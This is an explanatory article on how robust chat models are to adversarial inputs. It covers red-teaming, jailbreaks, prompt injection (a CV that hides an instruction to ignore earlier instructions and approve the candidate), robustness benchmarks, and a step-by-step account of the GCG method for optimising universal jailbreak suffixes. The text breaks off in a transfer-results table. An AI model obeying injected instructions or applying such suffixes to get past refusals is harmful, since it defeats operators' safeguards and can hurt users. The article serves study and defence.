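# How robust chat models are to adversarial attacks, and whether they can be relied on as defences

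## Chat models, adversarial inputs and the security roles proposed for them

A chat-tuned model is a language model trained further, after pretraining, to follow instructions in conversation and to refuse some requests. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone deliberately writes inputs to make it fail. Early findings conflicted. Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (February 2023), found that OpenAI's ChatGPT withstood altered inputs better than its predecessors, though far from perfectly. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), found strings of text that made ChatGPT comply with forbidden requests.

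Both results can be true, because they concern different inputs and different kinds of failure. They appear to conflict because the word "robust" can describe both.

### What chat tuning adds

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text that comes largely from the internet. Without further training, the model may continue a request instead of carrying it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of early versions. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of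 the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following instructions, including harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues call obeying harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, and they left training the models to refuse for later work. The tuned models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but more toxic text than GPT-3 models of equal size when asked for as much bias as possible.

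Chat models learned to refuse from a separate body of data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers hold two kinds of conversation through Anthropic's interface. In the first, workers asked for help and picked the better of two replies at each step. The second was red-teaming, an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses, in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse one. The two aims conflicted so strongly that a scoring model trained on one kind of choice did much worse than chance on the other. Chat models tuned only for helpfulness were far easier to red-team than models tuned for both. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same group, also separates the two aims and adds harmlessness to an assistant that starts out purely helpful.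 Such a model has learned a tendency to refuse, but it is still able to answer.

Red-teaming trains a model against attackers only up to a point. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly and sent the new versions back to the crowdworkers, but those workers typed their attacks by hand, and training fitted the model to what they had found. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) did their safety training with attacks that people had made on a different model, which had only a prompt asking it to be harmless. Someone who attacks after training faces a finished model and can keep looking until something works, if necessary with software that tries strings no crowdworker would think of typing. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, make this point about the alignment techniques of the time,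 which did not specifically account for inputs that an attacker had optimised. Developers have since trained on known jailbreaks too, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count this among several ad hoc defences, none of which gives a level of security that anyone can state formally.

### Inputs and attackers

An adversarial input is designed to make a model produce a wrong or forbidden output. For example, if a hotel uses a model to sort its reviews, a guest could trick it into classifying a complaint as praise by adding three compliments about the curtains.

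A perturbation is a small change to an input, such as a typo or a synonym, that does not affect the correct answer. "A terrific film" with one letter missing is still a favourable review, and a model that calls it unfavourable has made a mistake. The idea comes from image recognition. According to the survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023), researchers found in 2013 that pixel changes too slight for people to notice could make a classifier give the wrong label.

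A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a homework assistant refuses to give the answers to exercises. A pupil could get them by asking for a short story in which a teacher reads the answers aloud.

In prompt injection, a third party tries to redirect a model by placing instructions in content it will read, such as an email or a web page. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. A database can keep commands and data apart so that stored text never runs as a command, but a language model receives both as one stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C concludes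 that developers may never be able to fix the vulnerability completely. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls the CV case "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for instructions that the user types. Here, "prompt injection" on its own means the indirect kind.

Unlike perturbations, jailbreaks have no natural limit, which matters a great deal for measurement. Researchers who attack image classifiers often allow themselves to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando and colleagues explain that these attacks need such a limit because swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog also changes the right answer, so the classifier has not been fooled. A forbidden output is forbidden whatever the input was, so a jailbreaker may write anything. Some successful jailbreaks still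 give the user nothing new, such as when the user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it.

A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what attackers want, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. In an ordinary chat service, users control only the text of their own messages, while the operator's instructions and the markers between turns stay fixed. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also fine-tune it. Fine-tuning on a few new examples may remove the model's refusals, and results about prompts don't show whether it will. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) exclude fine-tuning from the threat model in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreaks, to study prompts alone.

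Attackers' knowledge of a model ranges from white-box to black-box access. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a slight change in each part of the input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. An outsider with an account usually has black-box access, but anyone has white-box access to a model whose weights are public. White-box access also suits evaluators who want to know how badly a model can fail.

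The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of test items, on which the attack achieves its aim. These two shares can differ widely. If an attack is tried ten times on each of 100 forbidden requests and succeeds exactly once on half of them, the ASR is 5% per attempt and 50% per request. The ASR also depends on what counts as success. This is easy to decide when the model had to choose a label and chose the wrong one. For jailbreaks, researchers mostly use a judge model to decide, and Rando and colleagues report that many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Xu and colleagues add that a high ASR may not recur when someone runs the same attack again.

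### Average error and worst-case error

Machine learning normally aims at a low average error. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. If inputs come from a distribution $D$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the worst-case version its standard form. They let an attacker alter each input before the model receives it, by any change $\delta$ from a set $S$ of allowed changes:

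$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

For text, $x+\delta$ means an edited version of $x$. The attacker looks for the edit that reaches the maximum inside the brackets, while the developer tries to choose $\theta$ so that this maximum stays small. A developer who succeeded would have a guarantee, but only against changes in $S$.

A hypothetical example shows how much average and worst-case error can differ. A model sorts a company's mail into complaints and everything else. Each message can be worded in 50 ways with the same meaning, customers use all 50 equally often, and the model misclassifies exactly one wording of each message. Its average error on ordinary mail is therefore 1 in 50, or 2%. An attacker who knows the model's weak spots can choose the misclassified wording every time, so its worst-case error is 100%. A second model misclassifies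 all 50 wordings of two messages in every hundred and no wordings of the rest. Its average error on ordinary mail is also 2%, but its worst-case error is only 2% because rewording a message doesn't help the attacker.

An attack's success also depends on the attacker's knowledge and effort. An attacker who does not know which wordings the first model misclassifies, but can see how it classifies each message, would need about 25 tries on average to find one.

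The worst case is harder to measure than to define, because the evaluator has to find the input that causes the highest loss, and an attack may fail only because it searched poorly. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their search was reliable, since they followed gradients from 100,000 random starting points around single images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. When they trained networks against this search, accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried was more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs. Text cannot be searched in the same way, because tokens cannot be changed by small fractions. When Carlini and colleagues set up cases in which they knew an adversarial text existed, the best automated attacks of early 2023 failed to find it.

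The formula fits jailbreaks badly, because $S$ would have to contain every possible text and the loss would have to measure harm, which nobody has formally defined. That leaves the simpler question of whether any input within the attacker's budget produces the forbidden output.

### Three security roles

The most familiar proposal is for the model itself to prevent misuse by refusing harmful requests. Mozes and colleagues list fraud, phishing emails, malware and misinformation among the uses that refusals and other safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker here is the user, who has no need for stealth, as Carlini and colleagues observe, and can keep trying until the provider closes the account. The harm from a failure depends on how much the answer adds to what the user could have found elsewhere. A rude limerick does no harm, but working malware may do a lot, and the user keeps it even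 if the developer fixes the weakness the next day. A model could prevent all misuse by refusing every request, but mistaken refusals make it less useful to honest users.

A model can also serve as a detector, which reads incoming material and decides whether it is phishing, spam or malware. The attacker is then the sender, who usually has no account on the system and may learn only whether the message got through. Unlike a jailbreaker, the sender has to keep the altered material effective, since a phishing email must still persuade its victim and malware must still run. Perturbations and the worst-case formula suit this role fairly well. Wang and colleagues warned of a case like this, in which a malicious user might slightly alter a fake news story to get it past a model. A missed message can lead to a stolen password or an infected computer, and a false alarm can hide a genuine invoice.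 Using a chat model as the detector adds a further weakness, because it may follow instructions in the text, as in the case of the CV, whereas an ordinary spam filter only computes a score from the text.

The third role is the guard model, a classifier that screens another model's inputs or outputs. Xu and colleagues describe how a filter in front can stop a suspicious prompt before the main model receives it, and a filter behind can withhold a harmful reply. The attacker, whether a user with a jailbreak or an outsider with a prompt injection, must get past both models with one attempt. How much harder that is depends on whether the two fail on the same inputs. A guard that blocks too much makes the main model useless for legitimate work. When an attack gets through, the harm depends on what the main model can do. A plain chatbot gives a bad answer, but a model that can send emails or call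 other software can do far more damage. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to those tools.

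## Resistance to fixed sets of altered inputs

ChatGPT's good early results came from fixed tests. For these tests, researchers alter a set of questions in advance, in ways that should leave the correct answers unchanged. They then give the same altered questions to every model they want to compare, without looking for any particular model's weaknesses. Fixed tests take few resources and are easy to repeat, and different laboratories can compare their results.

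Suppose a test has $n$ items, each with an original input $x_i$, a correct answer $y_i$ and an edit $\delta_i$. If $f(x)$ is a model's answer to $x$, its error rate on the test is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The worst-case formula lets an attacker choose the most damaging edit for the model in question. In a fixed test, $\delta_i$ is usually an edit that fooled some older model, and a different edit might do more harm to this one. The error rate is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case error for the same inputs. An adaptive attack, which someone designs or adjusts against the model it faces, looks for the failures that the fixed edits miss.

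### Tests made to fool BERT and RoBERTa

The main test in the ChatGPT study led by Jindong Wang was AdvGLUE, which Boxin Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. They took five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding exercises. The model has to judge whether a sentence from a film review is favourable (SST-2), whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether one passage follows from another (MNLI and RTE).

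The team applied 14 attack methods to these tasks. TextFooler, for example, finds the words that most affect a model's decision and swaps them for near-synonyms until the decision changes. TextBugger misspells those words instead. Other methods paraphrase a whole sentence or add irrelevant text, such as a random web address. Some items came from earlier tests that people wrote by hand.

An automatic attack needs an accessible model to work on, called a surrogate. The surrogates for AdvGLUE were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. BERT and RoBERTa, from 2018 and 2019, are trained to classify text, not to hold conversations. AdvGLUE kept an automatically altered item only if it fooled all three surrogates, and discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining item, and at least four had to choose the original answer.

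Few items survived this filtering. On film reviews, TextFooler fooled the surrogates 95% of the time before it and 9% afterwards. According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled people. The body of the paper breaks the losses down differently. There, 60–80% of the examples were removed earlier, because they did not fool the other surrogates or changed too many words. Of the rest, 30–40% failed because the crowdworkers disagreed and another 20–30% because the correct answer had changed.

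Checking the labels also ruled out many apparently successful attacks in *DecisionRobust* (2026), a newer test that covers text and images. Even on the final AdvGLUE items, individual crowdworkers agreed with the majority only 85–92% of the time, depending on the task, so a model can't realistically be expected to score 100%.

Models of the time did badly on AdvGLUE. ELECTRA averaged 93 on ordinary GLUE but scored 42 on AdvGLUE. BERT did worse than random guessing on every task, unsurprisingly, because the filter had kept items that fooled it.

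The other test, ANLI, contains new sentences instead of altered ones. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed crowdworkers a passage and asked them to write a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. The crowdworkers tried to make a model choose the wrong one of these three labels. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people then checked the crowdworkers' labels. One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The crowdworker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, and the model did not label this statement definitely correct, although it follows from the passage.

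ANLI's questions were written to fool BERT in the first round and increasingly well-trained groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third. The test sets contain only confirmed errors of these models, so the BERT model from the first round scores zero on that round's test. A newer model's score on ANLI measures how well it handles questions that were hard for BERT or RoBERTa. It doesn't measure how much altering a question lowers accuracy, because ANLI has no unaltered originals for comparison.

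### ChatGPT's scores

Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and nine other models zero-shot, meaning without training them on the tasks or giving them worked examples. For a film review, the prompt asked for the word "positive" or "negative". The test was small because OpenAI did not yet offer software access to ChatGPT in February 2023. The team used the 576 items in the public part of AdvGLUE and the 1,200 in ANLI's third round. They also tested translation, product reviews and medical diagnosis. They give a total of 2,089 examples, but their own list adds up to 2,237. The difference is 148, and SST-2 and QNLI each have 148 items, so they may have left one of these out of the sum.

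The other models ranged from DeBERTa and BART, with about 400 million parameters each, to OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which are closely related to ChatGPT. The table gives the attack success rates Wang and colleagues reported (lower is better).

| Test | Items | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | Best model other than ChatGPT | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 39.9% | 44.6% | 40.5% (Flan-T5) | 50.0% |
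| QQP | 78 | 18.0% | 55.1% | 28.2% (text-davinci-002) | 50.0% |
| MNLI | 121 | 32.2% | 44.6% | 44.6% (text-davinci-003) | 66.7% |
| QNLI | 148 | 34.5% | 38.5% | 38.5% (text-davinci-003) | 50.0% |
| RTE | 81 | 24.7% | 34.6% | 34.6% (text-davinci-003) | 50.0% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,200 | 55.3% | 62.9% | 57.7% (BART) | 66.7% |

ChatGPT came first on all six tests but still made some odd mistakes. For instance, it classified a question about the best things in "Hog Kong" as different from one about the best thing in Hong Kong.

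Some of the weaker models may not have been doing the tasks. GPT-J and BLOOM, which come from different developers, have identical rates on all six tests, and Flan-T5 matches both on QQP, QNLI and RTE. The simplest explanation is that each model gave every item on those tests the same label, although a copying error is also possible. If a model answers "equivalent" to everything, its errors don't measure the effect of typos. Part of ChatGPT's lead may therefore come from following the instructions, which chat tuning trains models to do.

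The name "attack success rate" also needs care here. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues copy their definition from *Adversarial GLUE*:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\frac{\mathbf{1}[f(A(x))\neq y]}{\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]},$$

where $A(x)$ is the altered version of $x$. Read literally, the formula divides by zero whenever the model gets an original wrong. The intended meaning is presumably the share of items that a model gets wrong after the alteration, out of those it got right before. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 original reviews correctly, and that after the alteration it gets 20 of those 80 wrong, along with the 20 that it had already misclassified. Its attack success rate in this sense is 20 out of 80, or 25%, while its plain error rate is 40%.

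The published figures are plain error rates. On SST-2, ChatGPT's 39.9% is 59 errors out of 148, and Flan-T5's 40.5% is 60. Nine of the ten models' rates on that test correspond to a whole number of errors out of 148, which would be very unlikely if the team had divided by a different number for each model. The formula could not apply to ANLI, because its items have no original versions. The rates therefore include questions that ChatGPT would have got wrong without any alteration, and Wang and colleagues do not report how the models did on the originals.

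### How much of the lead is chance

With so few items, luck matters. If a model's error rate on $n$ items is $p$, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For ChatGPT on SST-2, $p$ is 0.399 and $n$ is 148, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Its error rate on a much larger set of similar reviews could plausibly be between 32% and 48%. ChatGPT classified only one more review correctly than Flan-T5, so the test does not establish that ChatGPT is better at this task.

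On QQP, ChatGPT made 14 errors and text-davinci-003 made 43. The gap of 37 percentage points far exceeds the margin of error of about 14, so chance is not a credible explanation. ChatGPT's 10-point lead over text-davinci-002, which made 22 errors on the same items, is within the margin of 13, so the order of those two models is uncertain. On ANLI, ChatGPT is clearly ahead of text-davinci-003, but its 2.4-point lead over BART is within the margin of 4.

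The comparison is more reliable when the five AdvGLUE tasks are combined. ChatGPT got 183 of the 576 items wrong (32%), and the closely related text-davinci-003 got 248 wrong (43%). The margin of error on that 11-point difference is between 5 and 6 points, so ChatGPT did better overall. These margins assume that the items are independent. Some may be different alterations of the same sentence, in which case the true margins are somewhat wider.

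The results may also reflect memory of the training data, a problem that more items would not solve. Wang and colleagues thought ChatGPT might have seen all of GLUE in training, so they used other sources for their tests on unfamiliar kinds of text. The same concern applies to AdvGLUE, because most of its items are GLUE sentences with small changes and the same answers. A model that remembers the original sentence may get the altered version right without being robust.

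ChatGPT's lead was smaller or absent outside the adversarial classification tests. Text-davinci-003 scored higher than ChatGPT on all three quality measures when translating 30 AdvGLUE sentences into Chinese. ChatGPT tied with DeBERTa on 331 product reviews, and on 100 medical cases it scored 20.2 to text-davinci-003's 19.6.

### What the alterations themselves cost

Wang and colleagues stress that ChatGPT beat the other models on every adversarial classification task, although they also call adversarial inputs a major remaining threat. Mozes and colleagues, who cite the study in their survey of security weaknesses, acknowledge the improvement on older models but stress that ChatGPT's performance was far from perfect and that risks remain. The two papers do not disagree about any fact. Judging whether an error rate of 32% is a sign of strength or weakness would require knowing how ChatGPT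 did on the unaltered sentences.

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model family behind the early ChatGPT, compares accuracy on original and altered text. GPT-3.5 averaged 79% correct on the GLUE originals and 67% on AdvGLUE's larger test set. Its error rate rose from 21% to 33%, so nearly two thirds of the errors on altered text would be expected on ordinary text too. GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 9 points, from roughly 88% to 78%.

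The best specialised model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard fell much further, from 93% to 66%. GPT-3.5 was clearly worse than this model on ordinary text and about equal to it on altered text. GPT-3.5's score fell less partly because it started lower. The choice of items probably helped too, since the filter had selected edits that worked on BERT and RoBERTa, not edits that worked on GPT-3.5.

Warning the models about altered inputs made little difference. When the prompt included a warning that an adversary might add typos or swap synonyms, and asked the model to ignore such changes, GPT-4's score rose from 78.2% to 78.4% and GPT-3.5's fell slightly. Changing whole sentences did more damage than changing single words, with GPT-4 error rates of 32% and 20%. Even so, in one example GPT-4 changed its verdict on a film review when "experienced" became "skilled".

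### Harder items and altered instructions

*DecodingTrust* also introduced AdvGLUE++, a harder set of items. It built the set by running five of the word-level attacks from AdvGLUE on three newer surrogates, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, which are small open models that follow instructions much as ChatGPT does. It then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the altered inputs. This was still a fixed test, because the edits were not adjusted to either model.

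Scores were much lower on the items made against Alpaca than on AdvGLUE, falling from 78% to 56% on average for GPT-4 and from 67% to 49% for GPT-3.5. The items made against StableVicuna were the easiest of the three sets, but GPT-4 still scored only 63% on them. The models had not changed between the two tests, so a good score on AdvGLUE reflects the age of its surrogates as much as the model being tested.

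The fall varied widely between tasks, however. GPT-4 scored higher on the film reviews in the Alpaca set than on those in AdvGLUE (77% against 70%), but on QQP its score fell from 92% to 23%, well below random guessing. Faulty items may explain some of that drop. Replacing one word in a QQP item can easily turn a duplicate question into a different one, in which case the answer marked wrong is correct.

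*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), called PromptBench in earlier versions, alters only the instruction in a prompt, whereas AdvGLUE alters the text that the instruction applies to. When a model classifies reviews, for example, the instruction stays the same for every review, so one typo in it can affect every answer. Zhu and colleagues meant the edits mainly to imitate mistakes that ordinary users make, and in a check with human readers at least 85% found them acceptable.

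They measured the relative loss in performance:

$$\text{performance drop rate}=1-\frac{\text{score with the altered instruction}}{\text{score with the original instruction}}.$$

The drop rate is the share of its score that a model loses when inputs are altered, so a fall from 90% to 72% correct is a drop of 20%. ChatGPT's average drop across 13 datasets was 18%. Word-level edits did the most damage to the models as a group, and the two methods caused average drops of 31% and 33% (the paper's introduction gives 39%). Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about a third to about a fifth.

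Chat tuning did not guarantee robustness in these tests. Two chat-tuned open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, had the largest performance drops, at 69% and 51%. Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that Google trained to follow instructions, lost only 8%. But when Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 with and without chat tuning, the tuned version was generally more robust, so the tuning may have helped a model that was already fragile.

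GPT-4's average drop was also 8%, but on an easier test. For the other models, the software searched for edits that hurt the model being tested, which makes the attack adaptive. Attacking GPT-4 this way would have cost too much, so the team gave it the instructions already built against ChatGPT. Transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was built against, was weak in this study. The instructions built against ChatGPT lowered the performance of Flan-UL2 and the smaller Flan-T5 by between 0 and 8%, depending on the attack. GPT-4's 8% may therefore reflect poor transfer as much as robustness, as Zhu and colleagues warn.

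### One changed character

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In ChatGPT We Trust?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about ChatGPT. They started with 65 yes/no and multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly, so every later error replaced a correct answer. One question asked what birds do for a tree when they carry away its fruit. ChatGPT correctly answered that they help it to reproduce, but after "assists" in the question was changed to "assist", it answered that they help the tree to conquer.

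Some attacks had high success rates, and others had rates close to zero. On one set of ten yes/no questions, misspellings, look-alike letters and automatic paraphrases succeeded every time. Swapping in synonyms from a fixed list almost never worked. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT for its confidence in each option and used those numbers to choose which words to replace, the average success rate rose to 38%.

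The study's design raises these rates. For most of the attacks, the software could try up to ten altered versions of each question and needed only one to succeed. The team also used ChatGPT's default setting, under which the same question can get a different answer each time. A model that errs at random on 5% of attempts will fail at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time ($1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$), even on unaltered questions.

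Many of the alterations also changed the question's meaning. One paraphrase of the item about birds left out the fruit and said only that a bird helps the tree. The versions with look-alike letters scored between 0.14 and 0.28 on an automatic measure of similarity, where 1 means an identical meaning, although odd characters may distort such a measure. The samples were small too. The highest rate for paraphrases outside the yes/no questions, 86%, appears to be six questions out of seven.

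The complaint about meaning doesn't apply to the "assist" example, which shows that ChatGPT could give different answers to practically the same question. But it doesn't show how often a single character changes the answer, or whether ChatGPT would have repeated its wrong answer if the researchers had asked again.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, later used a related method on GPT-3.5 and the open model Llama 3, with checks on GPT-4o. Their software searched for edits that kept a question's meaning but lowered the model's stated confidence. Average confidence fell by as much as 30%, and in the worst cases the model also changed all of its originally correct answers. These edits too were fitted to the model under attack, so the results are weak evidence of how such models would do on a fixed test.

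### Results from 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT's scores from 2023 are out of date. Newer models have generally lost little accuracy on altered questions, but most of the recent studies use random or rule-based changes, and none of the figures below comes from a search for the most damaging edit.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) gave six models French questions with changes to spelling and other surface features. At the highest intensity, the changes lowered accuracy by an average of 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points, depending on the model. Typing errors lowered it most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones from the same family, but their probabilities were not always more stable. This matters to anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which cases a person should check. In an earlier study, *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual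 Legal Reasoning* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also did relatively well on multiple-choice law questions after software had replaced some of the words.

Robustness varies widely between models, which averages don't show. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 downloadable models on 500 typical voice-assistant requests. Typos were the most damaging change, while writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate model on clean text, at 72%, but it was fragile, losing almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. The study drew its random typos only once, so the exact ratio may be partly due to chance.

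How robust a model looks can depend on the questions used to test it. *LANTERN* (2026), which altered questions from several standard tests, describes the small model Gemma-2-2B as resilient across multiple benchmarks. But altering the answer options of a difficult science test reduced its accuracy by about 12%. The larger Phi-4 lost almost 10% on a set of reasoning puzzles under one kind of noise, while two other models improved slightly.

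In *Brittlebench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a leading commercial model, lost about as much performance as downloadable models did when the changes affected individual words or added context to the question. Its performance fell less when the changes only padded the prompt.

AdvGLUE is still in use. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) includes it and AdvGLUE++ in a set of 46 tests run on more than 120 models. The paper also compares two models with the same underlying architecture, one of which was made by distillation, in which developers train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This model learned only from the stronger model's text, with no correction on its own, and scored 2.6 out of 100 on the two adversarial tests combined, while the other scored 56.9. Guessing would earn at least 33, so the distilled model is probably failing to give usable answers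 at all, and its score may reflect broken instruction-following more than vulnerability to typos and synonyms.

All these tests use questions whose correct answer stays the same, and none of them tests spam or phishing detection. Models can do much worse when an edit adds a falsehood to the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested four leading models on questions about recent news, with and without false claims built in. The models scored between 88% and 96% on the ordinary questions. With the false claims, xAI's Grok 4 scored 70% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 19%, barely better than guessing among six options.

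## Suffixes that work across many requests and many models

AdvGLUE and similar tests allow only changes that leave the correct answer the same. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published by Zou and colleagues in July 2023, dropped that restriction. The researchers left a forbidden request unchanged and used software to search for a suffix, a string of tokens added to the end, that would make a chat model comply. Earlier that year, Carlini and colleagues had found that automated attacks on text were too weak to be useful. The new attack worked on open models, and some of the suffixes also worked on ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers could not see.

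### Universality and transfer

A universal suffix is one string that makes a model comply with many different requests. Suppose someone adds a suffix $s$ to each of $n$ forbidden requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and sends them to a model $m$. The suffix's success rate on that model is

$$U(s,m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[m \text{ complies with } x_i\,\Vert\,s\big],$$

where $\Vert$ means joining two pieces of text. The suffix is universal on $m$ if this rate is high for requests that played no part in building it. It transfers to another model $m'$ if someone built it on $m$ and $U(s,m')$ is high too. A suffix can easily have one property without the other, for example by working on every request to one model and on none to its competitor.

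A universal jailbreak is one strategy, though not necessarily one string, that works on most requests in a forbidden domain. A pupil who asks for a story in which a teacher reads the answers aloud is using a universal jailbreak if the trick works for most exercises, even though each story needs its own wording. A provider can block a known suffix by looking for the string, but that won't stop pupils from asking for stories.

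### How the search works

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that make the model begin its reply with an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun this way is likely to carry on. They did not use a complete harmful answer as the target, because a request has many possible answers and a target written for one request is useless for the next. The target includes the restatement because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word.

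Write $x$ for the whole input, including the suffix, and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of the desired opening. The probability that the model begins its reply with this opening is

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

and the loss that the attacker tries to minimise is its negative logarithm, $\mathcal{L}(x)=-\log p(y\mid x)$. If the opening has a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8. If the suffix raises the probability to one half, the loss falls to about 0.7.

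Trying every suffix is out of the question. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ strings of just ten tokens. The method of Zou and colleagues, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to decide which changes are worth trying. Each step has three parts:

1. For every position in the suffix, the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token. If $g_{i,w}$ is the gradient for token $w$ at position $i$, then replacing the current token $v$ with $w$ should change the loss by roughly $g_{i,w}-g_{i,v}$.
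2. This estimate is unreliable, because a token cannot change by a small fraction. The software therefore picks a random sample of the most promising replacements, runs the model on each and measures the actual loss.
3. It keeps the replacement with the lowest loss and starts again.

To get a universal suffix, the software adds up the losses for several requests. To encourage transfer, it also adds them up over several models:

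$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{m}\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}_{m}\big(x^{(j)}\,\Vert\,s\big).$$

The attacker adds requests to the sum one at a time, each only after the suffix has worked on all the earlier ones. The attacker needs white-box access to every model in the sum, but only black-box access to the final target.

### Results with full access to the model

Zou and colleagues created AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, mostly by having a model without safety training imitate examples they had written. They built one suffix using 25 of these instructions and tested it on 100 others. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply. On the open chat model Vicuna-7B, the suffix worked on all 25 training instructions and 98% of the held-out ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse, it worked on 88% and 84%. AutoPrompt, an older search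 method that fixes one position in advance and tests replacements only there, worked on 35% of the held-out instructions with Llama 2.

The main evidence for universality is that the suffixes work almost as well on held-out instructions as on the training instructions. However, the two sets of instructions were not very different. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, note that 25 of the original instructions contain the word "bomb".

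Meade and colleagues also repeated the experiment with three new suffixes per model. On Vicuna, the best suffix worked on 93% of held-out instructions and the average was 76%. On Llama 2, the best worked on 60% and the average was 38%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The original paper's 84% therefore looks like a lucky result. Meade and colleagues attribute the difference to which 25 instructions each team happened to draw.

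This replication used the original paper's automatic scoring method, which counts a reply as a success for the attacker unless it contains a typical refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Methods of this kind overstate how often attacks succeed. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compared a check based on the reply's opening words with GPT-4o's verdicts, which were based on the reply's meaning, and found that the simpler check substantially overestimated success.

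### Transfer to commercial models

For the transfer experiment, Zou and colleagues built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco. They tried them on 388 new instructions. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which each attack succeeded.

| Added to the instruction | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
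| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
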